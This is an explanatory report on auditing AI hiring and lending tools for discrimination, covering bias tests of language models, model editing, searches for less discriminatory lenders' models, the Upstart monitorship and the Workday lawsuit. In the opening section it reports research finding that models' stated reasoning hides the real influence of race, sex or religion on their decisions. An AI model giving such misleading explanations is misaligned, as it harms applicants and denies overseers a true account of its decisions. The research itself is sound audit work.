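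*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. A language model reads some applications and suggests details that might affect a decision. The software then adds or removes each detail, checks whether decisions change more often than chance would explain, and searches the tested model's reasoning for mentions of the detail. It reports a hidden influence if the detail affects decisions but is cited in the reasoning for no more than 30 percent of the reversed decisions.

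In hiring, the method found hidden preferences, mostly of 3 to 5 points, for women in five of seven models and for Black-sounding names in five. The clearest example comes from lending. Two loan applications had identical finances but different sentences about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one, citing the applicant's debts relative to income. It approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same debts. Overall, its approval rate was 3.7 points higher for applicants from minority religions, but it cited religion in only about an eighth of the decisions that changed with the applicant's religion.

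Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one racial cue in 67.5 percent of its initial answers, compared with 6 percent for GPT-4.1. But a mention doesn't show that race affected the decision. Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant, and many of the effects found in other models were not significant in Grok. Testing whether a model's explanation is true still requires changing the detail in question and seeing what happens to the decision.

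The automated method can test only the details that the first model suggests. An edit meant to change one detail may also change another. Arcuschin and colleagues discarded 42 percent of the suggested details for that reason, but some faulty edits probably remained.

### Editing race and sex inside the model

Warnings in the instructions had failed, so Karvonen and Marks tried changing the models themselves. As a language model processes a résumé, it represents the text internally as long lists of numbers. Researchers can often find a pattern in these numbers, called a direction, that corresponds to an idea such as sex. To find the direction for sex, Karvonen and Marks gave each model a separate set of invented texts about men and women, averaged the internal numbers for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They did the same for race.

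They then moved every applicant to the midpoint between the groups. Suppose texts about men average 3 along the direction for sex and texts about women average 7. The edit sets the value to 5 for everyone and leaves the rest of the representation alone. In symbols,

v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

where v is the model's list of numbers, u is the direction, v · u is the applicant's position along it, and b is the midpoint. The edit takes place at every layer of the model and for every piece of the text.

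The gaps in the realistic tests usually fell below 1 point and always below 2.5. Scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B.

The edit also worked when the résumés contained no names. Karvonen and Marks added membership of an alumni group from either a historically Black college (Howard or Morehouse) or a mostly white one (Georgetown or Emory), and the models favoured graduates of the Black colleges. The models could have been responding to something about the colleges other than race, but the gap shrank after the edit, which the researchers had derived from explicit signs of race in other texts. This is good evidence that the models were responding to race. A feature attribution could have listed the college without establishing this.

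The method requires access to a model's internal numbers, so the researchers could use it on the four models whose developers had published them, but not on GPT-4o or Claude. An employer who rents a model through a software company would also lack this access.

### What changing the name cannot reveal

A paired-profile test detects whether a model responds to a sign of group membership. Such a response is close to what the law calls disparate treatment, because the model treats the same application differently depending on the applicant's apparent race or sex. The study by An and colleagues is not a good example of testing for disparate impact, though Kim and Eisler cite it to show how easily an algorithm can be tested for it. An and colleagues deliberately gave every group the same average work history and education, whereas disparate impact often arises because real groups differ in such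 qualifications. Kim and Eisler also describe the study as 500 rounds of scoring, but the 500 were random subsamples of the results.

Suppose a scorer ignores names completely but penalises career gaps. It shortlists 50 percent of applicants without a gap and 10 percent of those with one. Among the applicants, 40 percent of women and 10 percent of men have a gap, perhaps because more of the women have taken time off to raise children. The shortlisting rates are

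women: 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 10 = 34 percent

men: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 = 46 percent

The model's impact ratio is 0.74, which fails the four-fifths rule. But changing Emily to Ryan on every résumé changes no decisions, because the model penalizes career gaps and the new name doesn't remove them. The auditor will therefore measure an effect of exactly zero, however many pairs of résumés they submit. Editing the model's representation of sex might not help either, since the penalty doesn't depend on that representation.

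*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) describes an Amazon résumé-ranking model, reported in 2018, that marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club". A test that changed the applicant's name but left the club in the résumé would not have detected this.

An auditor can vary the content instead. Adding a career gap to otherwise identical résumés would reveal the scorer's 40-point penalty. Multiplying this by the 30-point difference in how often women and men have gaps gives 12 points, the whole difference between 34 and 46 percent. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues can find such influences because it isn't limited to names. In the loan task, two models approved applicants 3 to 5 points more often when the applicants wrote formally or seemed proficient in English, which could put some immigrants at a disadvantage. But the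 auditor has to think of the right detail and know how common it is in each group. An outcome audit, which New York City requires for some hiring tools, compares the groups' rates directly.

In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) built about 61,000 résumés from US population statistics, so that education, experience, names and home states varied with race and sex roughly as they do in reality. They estimated how much of the gap in each model's scores between groups came through education and experience, and how much through names and addresses. In 6 of 120 cases, opposing effects cancelled out, leaving almost no overall gap. In another 6, the gap came only through education and experience, so changing only the names would not have revealed it.

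Yu and colleagues classify education and experience as business necessity, though they acknowledge that other classifications are possible. Their choice assumes that education and experience matter for the job. An employer would have to prove this, which Duke Power could not do.

The penalty for career gaps would need the same kind of evidence. *BiasLab* (2026) asked ten language models directly whether people with gaps perform as well as anyone else, and all of them leaned towards saying they do. Those answers do not show how the models would score an actual résumé, and according to the paper, no known published study had settled whether people with gaps do perform as well. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) notes that few studies have measured whether these models choose good employees at all, partly because outsiders rarely have résumés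 with a known correct ranking. A program that gave everyone the same score would pass every paired-profile test, so passing does not show that a system can judge applicants. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (Webster, 2025) found that some systems that appeared unbiased could not evaluate résumés competently.

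## How lenders search for a less discriminatory model

A plaintiff needs a less discriminatory alternative to win at the third step of the legal test for disparate impact. When the challenged practice is a model, the alternative is usually another model that someone has to build. US lenders have the most experience building these alternatives, because the law has forbidden them to discriminate for about fifty years and regulators regularly check whether they comply.

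### Many models with the same accuracy

Many models can do the same task with about equal accuracy but treat people differently, which is called model multiplicity. In the earlier hiring example, two models were both 92 percent accurate, but only one selected the two groups at equal rates. An employer who trained only the other model would not know that the disparity could be avoided.

*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke and colleagues, 2024) explains that multiplicity, the existence of many equally accurate models for the same task, arises because models can make the same number of mistakes but on different people. It concludes that an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity almost always exists.

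How much a model's impact ratio can improve depends on how many mistakes the model makes. In the earlier example, 400 of A's 1,000 applicants and 280 of B's are qualified, so a perfect model's impact ratio is fixed at 0.7. To select equal numbers from each group, a model must make at least 120 mistakes, by accepting unqualified people from B, rejecting qualified people from A, or both. That is 6 percent of the 2,000 applicants, so equal selection rates are possible at any accuracy up to 94 percent. Many models used in lending and hiring are much less accurate than that.

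This calculation shows that a suitable set of decisions exists, but not that a model could make those decisions from the inputs available. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) prove that finding a model with less disparity at a given level of performance is computationally intractable in general. They argue that this is unlikely to stop lenders in practice, because a lender needs an improvement, not the best possible model.

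### Who should have to look

The law is usually read as requiring the plaintiff to find a less discriminatory alternative, but Black and colleagues think the developer should do this. A rejected borrower rarely has access to the training data, the code or an expert. The developer has all of these and already trains many versions of a model to find the most accurate one. Recording each version's disparity as well would take little extra work, but a developer with no duty to do so will probably choose a version on accuracy alone.

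One legal argument for requiring firms to search for less discriminatory models concerns the second step of the disparate impact test, where the firm justifies its practice. Under this argument, a firm cannot call a model necessary if a reasonable effort would have found an equally accurate one with less disparity. Some older law supports this view. Soon after *Griggs*, a federal appeals court held in *Robinson v. Lorillard* that an employer had to show that no acceptable alternative existed. In 1975 the Supreme Court described a separate third step for plaintiffs, but it did not expressly reject the *Lorillard* approach. Under the Uniform Guidelines of 1978, employers were expected to look for alternatives when validating a test.

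The Civil Rights Act of 1991 is harder to reconcile with this reading because it requires the plaintiff to demonstrate the alternative. It also refers courts to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before *Wards Cove*, but does not specify what that law was. A court could adopt the duty Black and colleagues propose, but the statute does not clearly require it.

### A search step by step

A lender starts with its existing model, called the baseline, and trains other candidate models. It can change which inputs the candidates use, how they handle missing data, or technical settings such as the depth of a decision tree. It can also repeat the same training procedure with a different random seed, which changes, for example, the order in which the procedure uses the records.

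To compare groups, the lender needs to know applicants' race, which lenders rarely record except for mortgages. Many estimate it from surnames and addresses with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. The method starts with census figures on the racial makeup of people with a given surname and updates them with the applicant's neighbourhood, using Bayes' rule:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

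Suppose 40 percent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 percent are white. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 3 of every 10,000 Black people in the country and 1 of every 10,000 white people. Multiplying each surname percentage by the neighbourhood figure for the same race gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Black and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for white, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.6), or 67 percent. The lender can then count this person as two-thirds of a Black applicant and one-third of a white one. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives.

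Errors in these estimates carry over into the measured disparity. For example, a lender might have equal numbers of Black and white applicants, with approval rates of 40 and 60 percent, and estimates that give everyone a 90 percent chance of belonging to their true group. The lender would calculate a Black approval rate of 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 percent and a white rate of 58 percent, giving an impact ratio of 0.72 instead of the true 0.67. Errors can also exaggerate the disparity. If Black applicants in mostly white neighbourhoods have higher incomes, they are more likely to get loans and also more likely to count as white, which makes the measured Black approval rate too low.

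The lender then measures each candidate's accuracy and impact ratio on data it kept out of training. The results might look like this:

| Model | Accuracy | Impact ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 85.0% | 0.78 |
| Candidate 1 | 84.8% | 0.79 |
| Candidate 2 | 84.1% | 0.86 |
| Candidate 3 | 83.2% | 0.91 |

The choice now depends on the lender's tolerance, meaning how much accuracy it is willing to give up. A lender that accepts no loss keeps the baseline, one with a tolerance of one percentage point chooses Candidate 2, and one with a tolerance of two points chooses Candidate 3. Before switching, the lender should also check that the new model does not create a disparity for another group, such as women or older people.

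### When to stop

Critics of a duty to search object that it has no limit, because training one more candidate might always turn up a better model. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2026) propose a stopping rule in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.

The lender repeats a training procedure that has some randomness in it, discards any model that is not accurate enough, and keeps track of the smallest gap in selection rates so far, called u. The expected gain from one more model is the chance that it beats u, multiplied by the average improvement if it does. That improvement can't exceed u, because the smallest possible gap is zero. The chance is unknown, but Hays and colleagues prove an upper limit for it. After t models, where t is at least 2, the limit is

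1 − ((t − 1)/α + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

Here α is the risk the lender accepts that the limit will fail at some point in the search. The lender stops once u times this limit falls below the cost of training another model divided by the value of removing one unit of disparity.

With α at 5 percent and a best gap of 10 percentage points, the expected gain from another model is at most 4.1 points after 11 models, 1.1 points after 61, and 0.18 points after 501. These limits are cautious because the formula has to hold whenever the lender chooses to stop, even after an unlucky run. By symmetry, the 62nd model has on average only a 1 in 62 chance (1.6 percent) of being the best so far, but the formula allows for 11 percent.

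Hays and colleagues tested the rule on three public datasets. The models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, whether people in Alabama had a job, and whether mortgage applicants in New York got their loans. They used three common types of model and compared white people with everyone else. For each combination of dataset and model type, they drew 45 samples of 3,000 people and trained 5,000 models on each sample. They estimated that renting the computing power for the whole study, about 4 million models, would cost around $165.

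The highest and lowest disparities among retrained models often differed by about 20 percent, while accuracy usually varied by less than 5 percent. The main exception was random forests, which combine many decision trees, on the mortgage data, where choosing the model with the least disparity might have lowered accuracy by about 5 percent. Most of the reduction in disparity came from the first 60 or so models, after which each new one reduced it by only hundredths of a percent on average. The stopping rule generally allowed tens of unnecessary models, and even more on the mortgage data.

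A real lender would probably gain less from retraining, because the 20 percent is the distance between two extremes and most lenders would start somewhere in the middle. Lenders also train on hundreds of thousands or millions of records, and Hays and colleagues expect models to vary less with more data.

The guarantee also applies only to the training procedure the lender chose to repeat. In the earlier lending example, the credit bureau may have failed to record rent payments by members of group B. A lender could retrain on the incomplete records, prove that more retraining was pointless, and never try adding the rent payments.

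### What lenders do in practice

Fair lending examinations are confidential, so outsiders have known little about how lenders run these searches. For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors about the searches. Every interviewee at a lender covered by the law described a dedicated fair lending team.

These teams usually begin by reviewing a model's inputs. Some institutions sort inputs into green, yellow and red lists. They allow green inputs because their connection to creditworthiness is clear, analyse yellow ones further, and ban red ones. The teams then test the riskiest models, such as those that set prices or approve loans, for disparate impact. Many lenders use BISG for this, partly because the CFPB published a paper on the method.

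If the test finds a disparity, most lenders look for an alternative by dropping one input at a time and retraining, so a model with 40 inputs yields 40 candidates. Several participants said this no longer works for complex models, and FinRegLab's tests support that claim. A few lenders train thousands of candidates and pick the fairest one whose performance is within 1 or 2 percent of the baseline's.

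Other lenders accept no loss in performance. One vendor recalled modellers who insisted that a change of 0.000001 in AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks good borrowers above bad ones, was meaningful. Another vendor thought it was inconsistent for a lender to let a model get 2.5 or 5 percent worse before retraining it but refuse the same loss to reduce a disparity. Executives make the final decision, and they may reject an alternative model and accept the legal risk.

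Many lenders also keep racial data away from the people who build the models, because they fear that using it in development would be disparate treatment, so a separate team runs the tests. One engineer said modellers were told to change a model without seeing the analysis that showed what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers an automatic bias check but limited how often they could run it, since enough runs might indirectly reveal applicants' race.

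Participants said that lenders search for less discriminatory models mainly because of examiners. Financial regulators inspect lenders routinely, while the EEOC almost always waits for a complaint. One lawyer said their institution searched for alternatives more to avoid an unpleasant examination than to avoid lawsuits. But examiners gave little guidance on methods or tolerances, and lenders tended to stop at whatever the examiners accepted. Some lenders tested only for race and sex. One engineer saw a large difference between lenders that wanted to find a better model and those that wanted to show they had tried.

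The sample did not include small institutions, and participants may have described their own compliance work too generously. Since the interviews, the CFPB has removed disparate-impact liability from Regulation B, which has probably weakened the pressure from examiners that participants described.

### Measuring whether an input is a proxy

Lenders that sort inputs into lists have no agreed measure of how closely an input may be related to race. Sharma (2026) proposes one in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*. Sharma works for Upstart, an online lending platform that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods.

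Correlation and mutual information average over the whole population, so they can be low even when an input strongly predicts group membership for a few people. In one of Sharma's simulations, a group made up 20 percent of the population, and 1 percent of people had a rare value of an input. Even when about 92 percent of the people with that value belonged to the group, the mutual information was only 0.014.

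Sharma's test instead finds the value or range of values where the group's share is highest. It treats the input as a proxy if that share reaches

T = kπ / (1 − π + kπ)

where π is the group's share of the whole population, and k is how many times more common the value must be among members than among everyone else. With k at 19, the threshold is 83 percent for a group that makes up 20 percent of the population and 37 percent for one that makes up 3 percent. A single threshold for all groups would demand much stronger evidence for small ones. The lender still has to choose k, so the test makes that judgement explicit without settling it. When race is itself an estimate, Sharma recommends a lower threshold, because errors in the estimates make proxies look weaker.

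Lenders usually delete an input they consider a proxy. Sharma's alternative is to train a second model that adjusts the input so that it reveals less about group membership. In census data from California, low education was a weak proxy for belonging to the category "some other race". Deleting education from a model that predicted income lowered its AUC from 0.896 to 0.887. One version of Sharma's method avoided between 51 and 89 percent of that loss, depending on the strength of the adjustment.

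The test examines one input at a time, so it can miss inputs that act as a proxy together. In an earlier example, ten independent facts were each one and a half times as common in group B as in group A. Each fact would pass the test easily, even with k at 3, but the combination of all ten is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, times as common in B. Sharma acknowledges this and relies on disparate impact tests to deal with such combinations.

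### The Upstart dispute

The most fully documented public argument over tolerance is about Upstart, whose model uses applicants' education as well as their finances. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged applicants from historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges more than similar applicants from other colleges. Upstart disputed this. The CFPB separately required Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives.

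In December 2020 Upstart, the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund appointed the law firm Relman Colfax as an independent monitor. By then Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance exam scores to grouping them by graduates' average income. It also made an adjustment that gave colleges attended mainly by one minority group the same average as the rest.

The monitor found no strong evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, though its tests couldn't detect combinations that formed inside the model. It did find that the impact ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, the threshold it used instead of 0.8. National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities* quoted Upstart's reply that such disparities were "an industry-wide challenge".

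The monitor then tried many combinations of inputs and settings. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) compares two of the resulting models with the baseline. The error score in the table is Upstart's own measure, which covers defaults and early repayments because both affect what a loan earns.

| Compared with the baseline | Model 2 | Model 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
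| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Impact ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 0.90 for every group tested |
| Loan offers accepted | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

The monitor judged Model 2 accurate enough and Model 4 too inaccurate, based on the uncertainty in the baseline's own error score. Upstart split its data into five parts, trained the model on four, measured the error on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested every part. The average error had a standard error of 10 points, so a new set of data would give an average within 10 points of the original about 68 percent of the time. Upstart had accepted that uncertainty when it launched the baseline, so the monitor argued that a court would probably accept an alternative within the same range. With 15 measurements, the range would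 shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just fall within it.

Upstart objected that this was the wrong comparison. Its own method tests both models on the same parts of the data and looks at the difference on each part. Suppose the baseline's errors on five parts are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and the alternative's are 5 points higher on each. The alternative's average of 505 is within one standard error (about 7) of the baseline's average of 500, so the monitor's method would not count this as a loss. Upstart's method would, because the alternative did worse on all five parts. The monitor replied that a detectable loss can still be too small to matter.

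Upstart was right about how to tell whether one model is more accurate than another. The monitor correctly objected that Upstart's method doesn't show whether the difference matters, but the monitor's range doesn't show that either. The range shrinks as the lender collects more data, even though a 5-point loss in accuracy matters just as much as before.

The evidence was mixed on how much Upstart would lose by using Model 2. Model 2 predicted defaults as well as the baseline did. But Upstart typically replaced its model for a gain of just 1 point, which suggests that a 4.8-point loss mattered to it. The profit estimates can't settle the question, because they assume the baseline's predictions are exactly right, and the monitor knew they weren't.

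Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished, so the monitor recommended its method for future models instead of recommending Model 2. Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other advice, including the 0.90 threshold and a test before every update, but refused to use the monitor's tolerance, saying its investors were highly sensitive to accuracy. According to Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report on AI*, Upstart offered its own approach to finding alternatives, and the monitor did not validate Upstart's claims about that approach.

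The monitorship ended in March 2024 without agreement. The monitor, Relman Colfax, warned in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024) that if lenders insist on exactly equal performance, even an elaborate search could become "window-dressing". Developers build the baseline model to score as well as possible on one measure, so alternatives often score slightly worse on it. The monitor's search therefore supports the claim that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists, but only if "equally accurate" allows for a small loss.

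### Whether an alternative works on new data

An alternative model may perform well on the data used to find it but worse on new applicants. If 1,000 candidates all have a true gap of 10 percentage points, and each is measured with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best one will appear to have a gap of about 3.5 points. Real candidates usually share test data, so their errors are related and the effect is smaller, but the best candidate from a large search will still tend to look better than it is. A firm could exploit this by reporting improvements that exist only in its training data, which some researchers call "D-hacking".

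Laufer and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a model memorises the firm's old records, accepts exactly the people in them who had repaid, and accepts every new applicant. It would have perfect accuracy on the old data and no disparity on the new data, but no lender could use it.

A lender can guard against this by setting aside some data before the search begins and testing only the chosen model on it. Laufer and colleagues generated alternative models at random and found that some reduced disparities on data not used to train them, sometimes without performing worse.

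A baseline model's advantage in accuracy over a less discriminatory alternative may not last. Relman Colfax trained a simplified version of Upstart's model, as the baseline, and a less discriminatory alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the baseline's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of the five parts of the data.

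This supports the monitor's case, but the monitor had used data up to early 2021 to decide which inputs the alternative model should leave out, so some information from the test period influenced that model. The comparison also covered only errors, so it doesn't show whether the smaller disparity lasted.

In a lawsuit, setting data aside is no longer possible, because the plaintiff can design an alternative after seeing all the records. Newer applications can show whom each model would select, but not which model is more accurate, because loans take years to repay and nobody knows whether the applicants the lender refused would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to judge whether an alternative could reasonably be expected to work on future applicants, partly by checking whether it is much more complicated than the lender's own model. This gives the judge a lot of discretion,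 but they argue that no definition based only on measured performance could exclude the model that memorised its records.

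## The Workday lawsuit and what a court can see

A rejected applicant who sues lacks the records and model that a lender uses to search for a less discriminatory alternative. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a lawsuit in federal court in San Francisco, as the first to broadly target the AI software that large US employers use to screen applicants. After almost four years, the court has not yet decided whether the software discriminates.

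### A hundred rejections

Workday sells software that employers use to collect, sort and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools, and that every company rejected him. According to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025), he filed a charge with the EEOC in June 2021, the agency dismissed it in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023. Other applicants have since joined him.

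The plaintiffs allege that Workday trains its tools on data about employers' current staff, so the tools may reproduce the biases of earlier hiring. Workday disputes this, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs add that Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have revealed his race. But a sign that an applicant is Black can also help the applicant, as it did with the language models Karvonen and Marks tested.

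Some of the rejections came very quickly, including one that arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after Mobley had applied. Judge Rita Lin accepted this as a possible sign of automation, though *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), an article in the *Employee Relations Law Journal*, cautions that the inference still needed testing. An employer's own fixed rule, such as refusing anyone without a required licence, could reject applicants just as quickly without any AI.

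A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination by itself. Citing a Workday witness, the plaintiffs say that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million job offers, about one for every 13 applications. If 3.5 million people each sent 100 applications, and every application had the same chance, about 1 in 2,700 of those people, or 1,300 in total, would get no offers through luck alone. Real chances also vary a great deal between people and jobs. To show a disparate impact, Mobley has to find out how other applicants fared.

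### What the court has ruled

The federal laws Mobley relies on mostly apply to employers, and Workday was not the employer for these jobs. The court dismissed his first complaint but let him amend it, and the EEOC filed a brief supporting him, as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) recounts.

In July 2024 Lin allowed much of the new version to proceed. She held that a company can be liable as an employer's agent if employers have delegated some of their traditional functions to it. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) identifies those functions here as rejecting candidates and advancing them to interviews. Workday would not be liable if its software only carried out employers' instructions, as a spreadsheet does when an employer uses it to sort applicants by age. But Mobley had alleged that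 the software itself recommended some candidates and rejected others. Lin wrote that distinguishing between software and human decision-makers "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted in JD Supra's *OFCCP Week In Review*, 2024). She rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, leaving the claim of disparate impact.

At this stage of a case, a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true. The ruling therefore established that a software vendor can be liable, but not that Workday's tools had treated Mobley or anyone else unfairly.

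In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age claim to proceed as a collective action, in which people with similar claims can opt in to a single case. It was open to people aged 40 or over who had applied through Workday since September 24, 2020 and had not received its recommendation. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), applicants met that last condition if Workday's AI had scored, sorted, ranked or screened them and the result was something other than a recommendation. The result also had to either reach the employer or reject the applicant automatically.

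One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, uses AI to compare the skills in a job posting with those in an application. It rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Workday argued that it doesn't recommend anyone and that employers choose whether to switch the tool on. Lin replied that a "low" score could count as a refusal to recommend, and that the collective covered only people whose applications had gone through the AI.

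She described the recommendation system as a "unified policy". The court could decide for the whole group at once whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, because the answer did not depend on how much weight each employer gave the scores or on whether each applicant was qualified.

This ruling was provisional too. Lin applied a standard close to the one for deciding whether a complaint is plausible, and the only immediate effect was that applicants would be notified of the case. She left Workday free to show later that its system does not operate uniformly.

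More than 15,000 people have since joined the collective. In 2026 Lin also ruled that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law and refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

On June 22, 2026, she decided that California's anti-discrimination law can protect applicants who live outside the state and apply for jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. She also allowed a claim to proceed that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as employment gaps. Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* reports that she struck a new race claim and a theory that Workday was a direct employer, because the plaintiffs had added both without permission.

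In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify a class action over race, sex, age and disability. People generally don't have to opt in to a class, so this one could include millions. On November 10 Workday opposed the request and asked her to dissolve the age collective. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

### Workday's defence

Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions. In its November filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge".

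In its filings, Workday mainly disputes that there was a unified policy. The plaintiffs now challenge three features: Candidate Skills Match; Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which suggests past applicants to recruiters. Workday says that two companies built these features and trained them on different data, and that each customer decides which to use and how to configure them. The customer's recruiters and managers then choose whom to reject. Workday therefore argues that a court could assess its role only job by job.

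Workday also argues that the plaintiffs lack evidence. It says that for most of the people in the collective, nothing shows that its AI scored them. The plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained did not include it. Applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not.

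That last point is weaker than it looks, because most applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses. Suppose employers with the features switched on interview 6 percent of applicants over 40 and 10 percent of younger ones, while other employers interview 8 and 10 percent, giving impact ratios of 0.6 and 0.8. If the employers and jobs are otherwise alike, this would be good evidence that the features increase the disparity. But 94 percent of older applicants to the first group of employers would go without an interview, compared with 92 percent for the second, a difference that few of them could notice.

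### What the plaintiffs cannot see

To compare the employers this way, the plaintiffs would need to know whether an algorithm processed each application, which component affected the result, how the other applicants fared, and how old they were.

An applicant usually sees only the employer's website and a refusal. Workday can see which customers have enabled its AI features and, with a customer's consent, can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score.

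The component matters because hiring has several stages. Suppose a matching score, a ranking and a recruiter's review each let applicants over 40 through at 90 percent of the rate for younger applicants. Each stage passes the four-fifths rule, but the ratio for the whole process is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73, which fails. Workday would still be responsible for only part of that gap.

The plaintiffs asked Workday for its customers' applicant records and its own bias-testing data to learn how other applicants had fared. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused both requests on May 29, 2026 (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*). Customers own the applicant records under Workday's standard contract (CDF Labor Law, 2026). The contract lets Workday hand over a customer's data if a court orders it to, but Beeler held that this did not give Workday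 the control that the rules for gathering evidence require. Some of the employers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday.

Beeler ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the bias tests, because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. Workday did not waive the privilege by publishing a fact sheet that mentioned its bias testing. A company can therefore tell the public that it tests its tools and still withhold the results from the people suing it. The plaintiffs won access to the demographic reports that Workday files with the government as an employer, because the company uses the same AI tools in its own hiring.

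Even complete applicant records might not include ages. Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could often be used instead, as a court had proposed in an earlier case against Google.

The plaintiffs' lawyers share the blame for the missing evidence. Lin wrote in January, in the *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026), that the lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel". They had received a list of Workday's customers three months earlier but had not subpoenaed any of them, and they seemed to have left entire volumes of documents unread.

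### Whether an algorithm is easier to challenge than a manager

Kim and Eisler argue that disparate impact law fits algorithms better than it fits the human decision-makers for whom Congress and the courts designed it. A manager might judge the same résumé differently depending on the time of day, the previous candidate or their own mood, so a gap in a company's hiring may result from thousands of separate habits. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone. Even a language model whose individual answers vary has stable averages over many applicants. An expert with access to the algorithm can change one input, run it again and measure the difference.

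An algorithm is also easier to identify as a particular employment practice. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected a class action covering about 1.5 million women because Wal-Mart had left decisions to individual managers, and the plaintiffs could not show the managers used their discretion in a common way. Kim and Eisler say Lin's "unified policy" is what was missing in that case.

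Kim and Eisler do not think opacity protects the defendant. At the first step of the legal test, the plaintiff needs to show only that the outcomes differ, which doesn't require seeing inside the model. At the second, the employer has to justify the practice, and it will struggle to prove that it needs a model it cannot explain. At the third, a developer can remove an input, retrain the model and measure the result, which nobody can do with a manager's thinking. Human thought is also a black box, and courts have always had to judge it by its effects. Kim and Eisler add that judges who worry about interfering with human discretion should worry less about interfering with a model, because a model has no discretion.

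Their argument is strong when one employer runs one model on all its applicants and the plaintiff has the list of decisions. Law professors such as Pauline Kim (not the Kim of Kim and Eisler) take the opposing view. In *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* (2017), she called the doctrine "a poor fit" for algorithmic employment decisions because its elements do not readily apply to data-driven systems. Ifeoma Ajunwa argued in 2021 that opacity and trade secrets obstruct plaintiffs.

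The poor fit is clearest at the second step, where an employer can defend a test by showing that people who score higher do the job better. Training a model means searching for this kind of correlation, so a developer may be able to supply the evidence without understanding how the model works. The model's opacity would then hurt the defendant's case much less than Kim and Eisler expect. Even if the performance ratings reflect prejudice, the evidence will look just as good, as it did in the first hiring example.

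The Workday case gives each side some support. Lin treated the software as a single practice, but only provisionally and under a looser standard than the one in *Wal-Mart*. Workday's evidence about separate features and customer settings may still change her mind. Employers using the same algorithm can hire differently if, for example, one interviews only "strong" matches and another ignores the scores.

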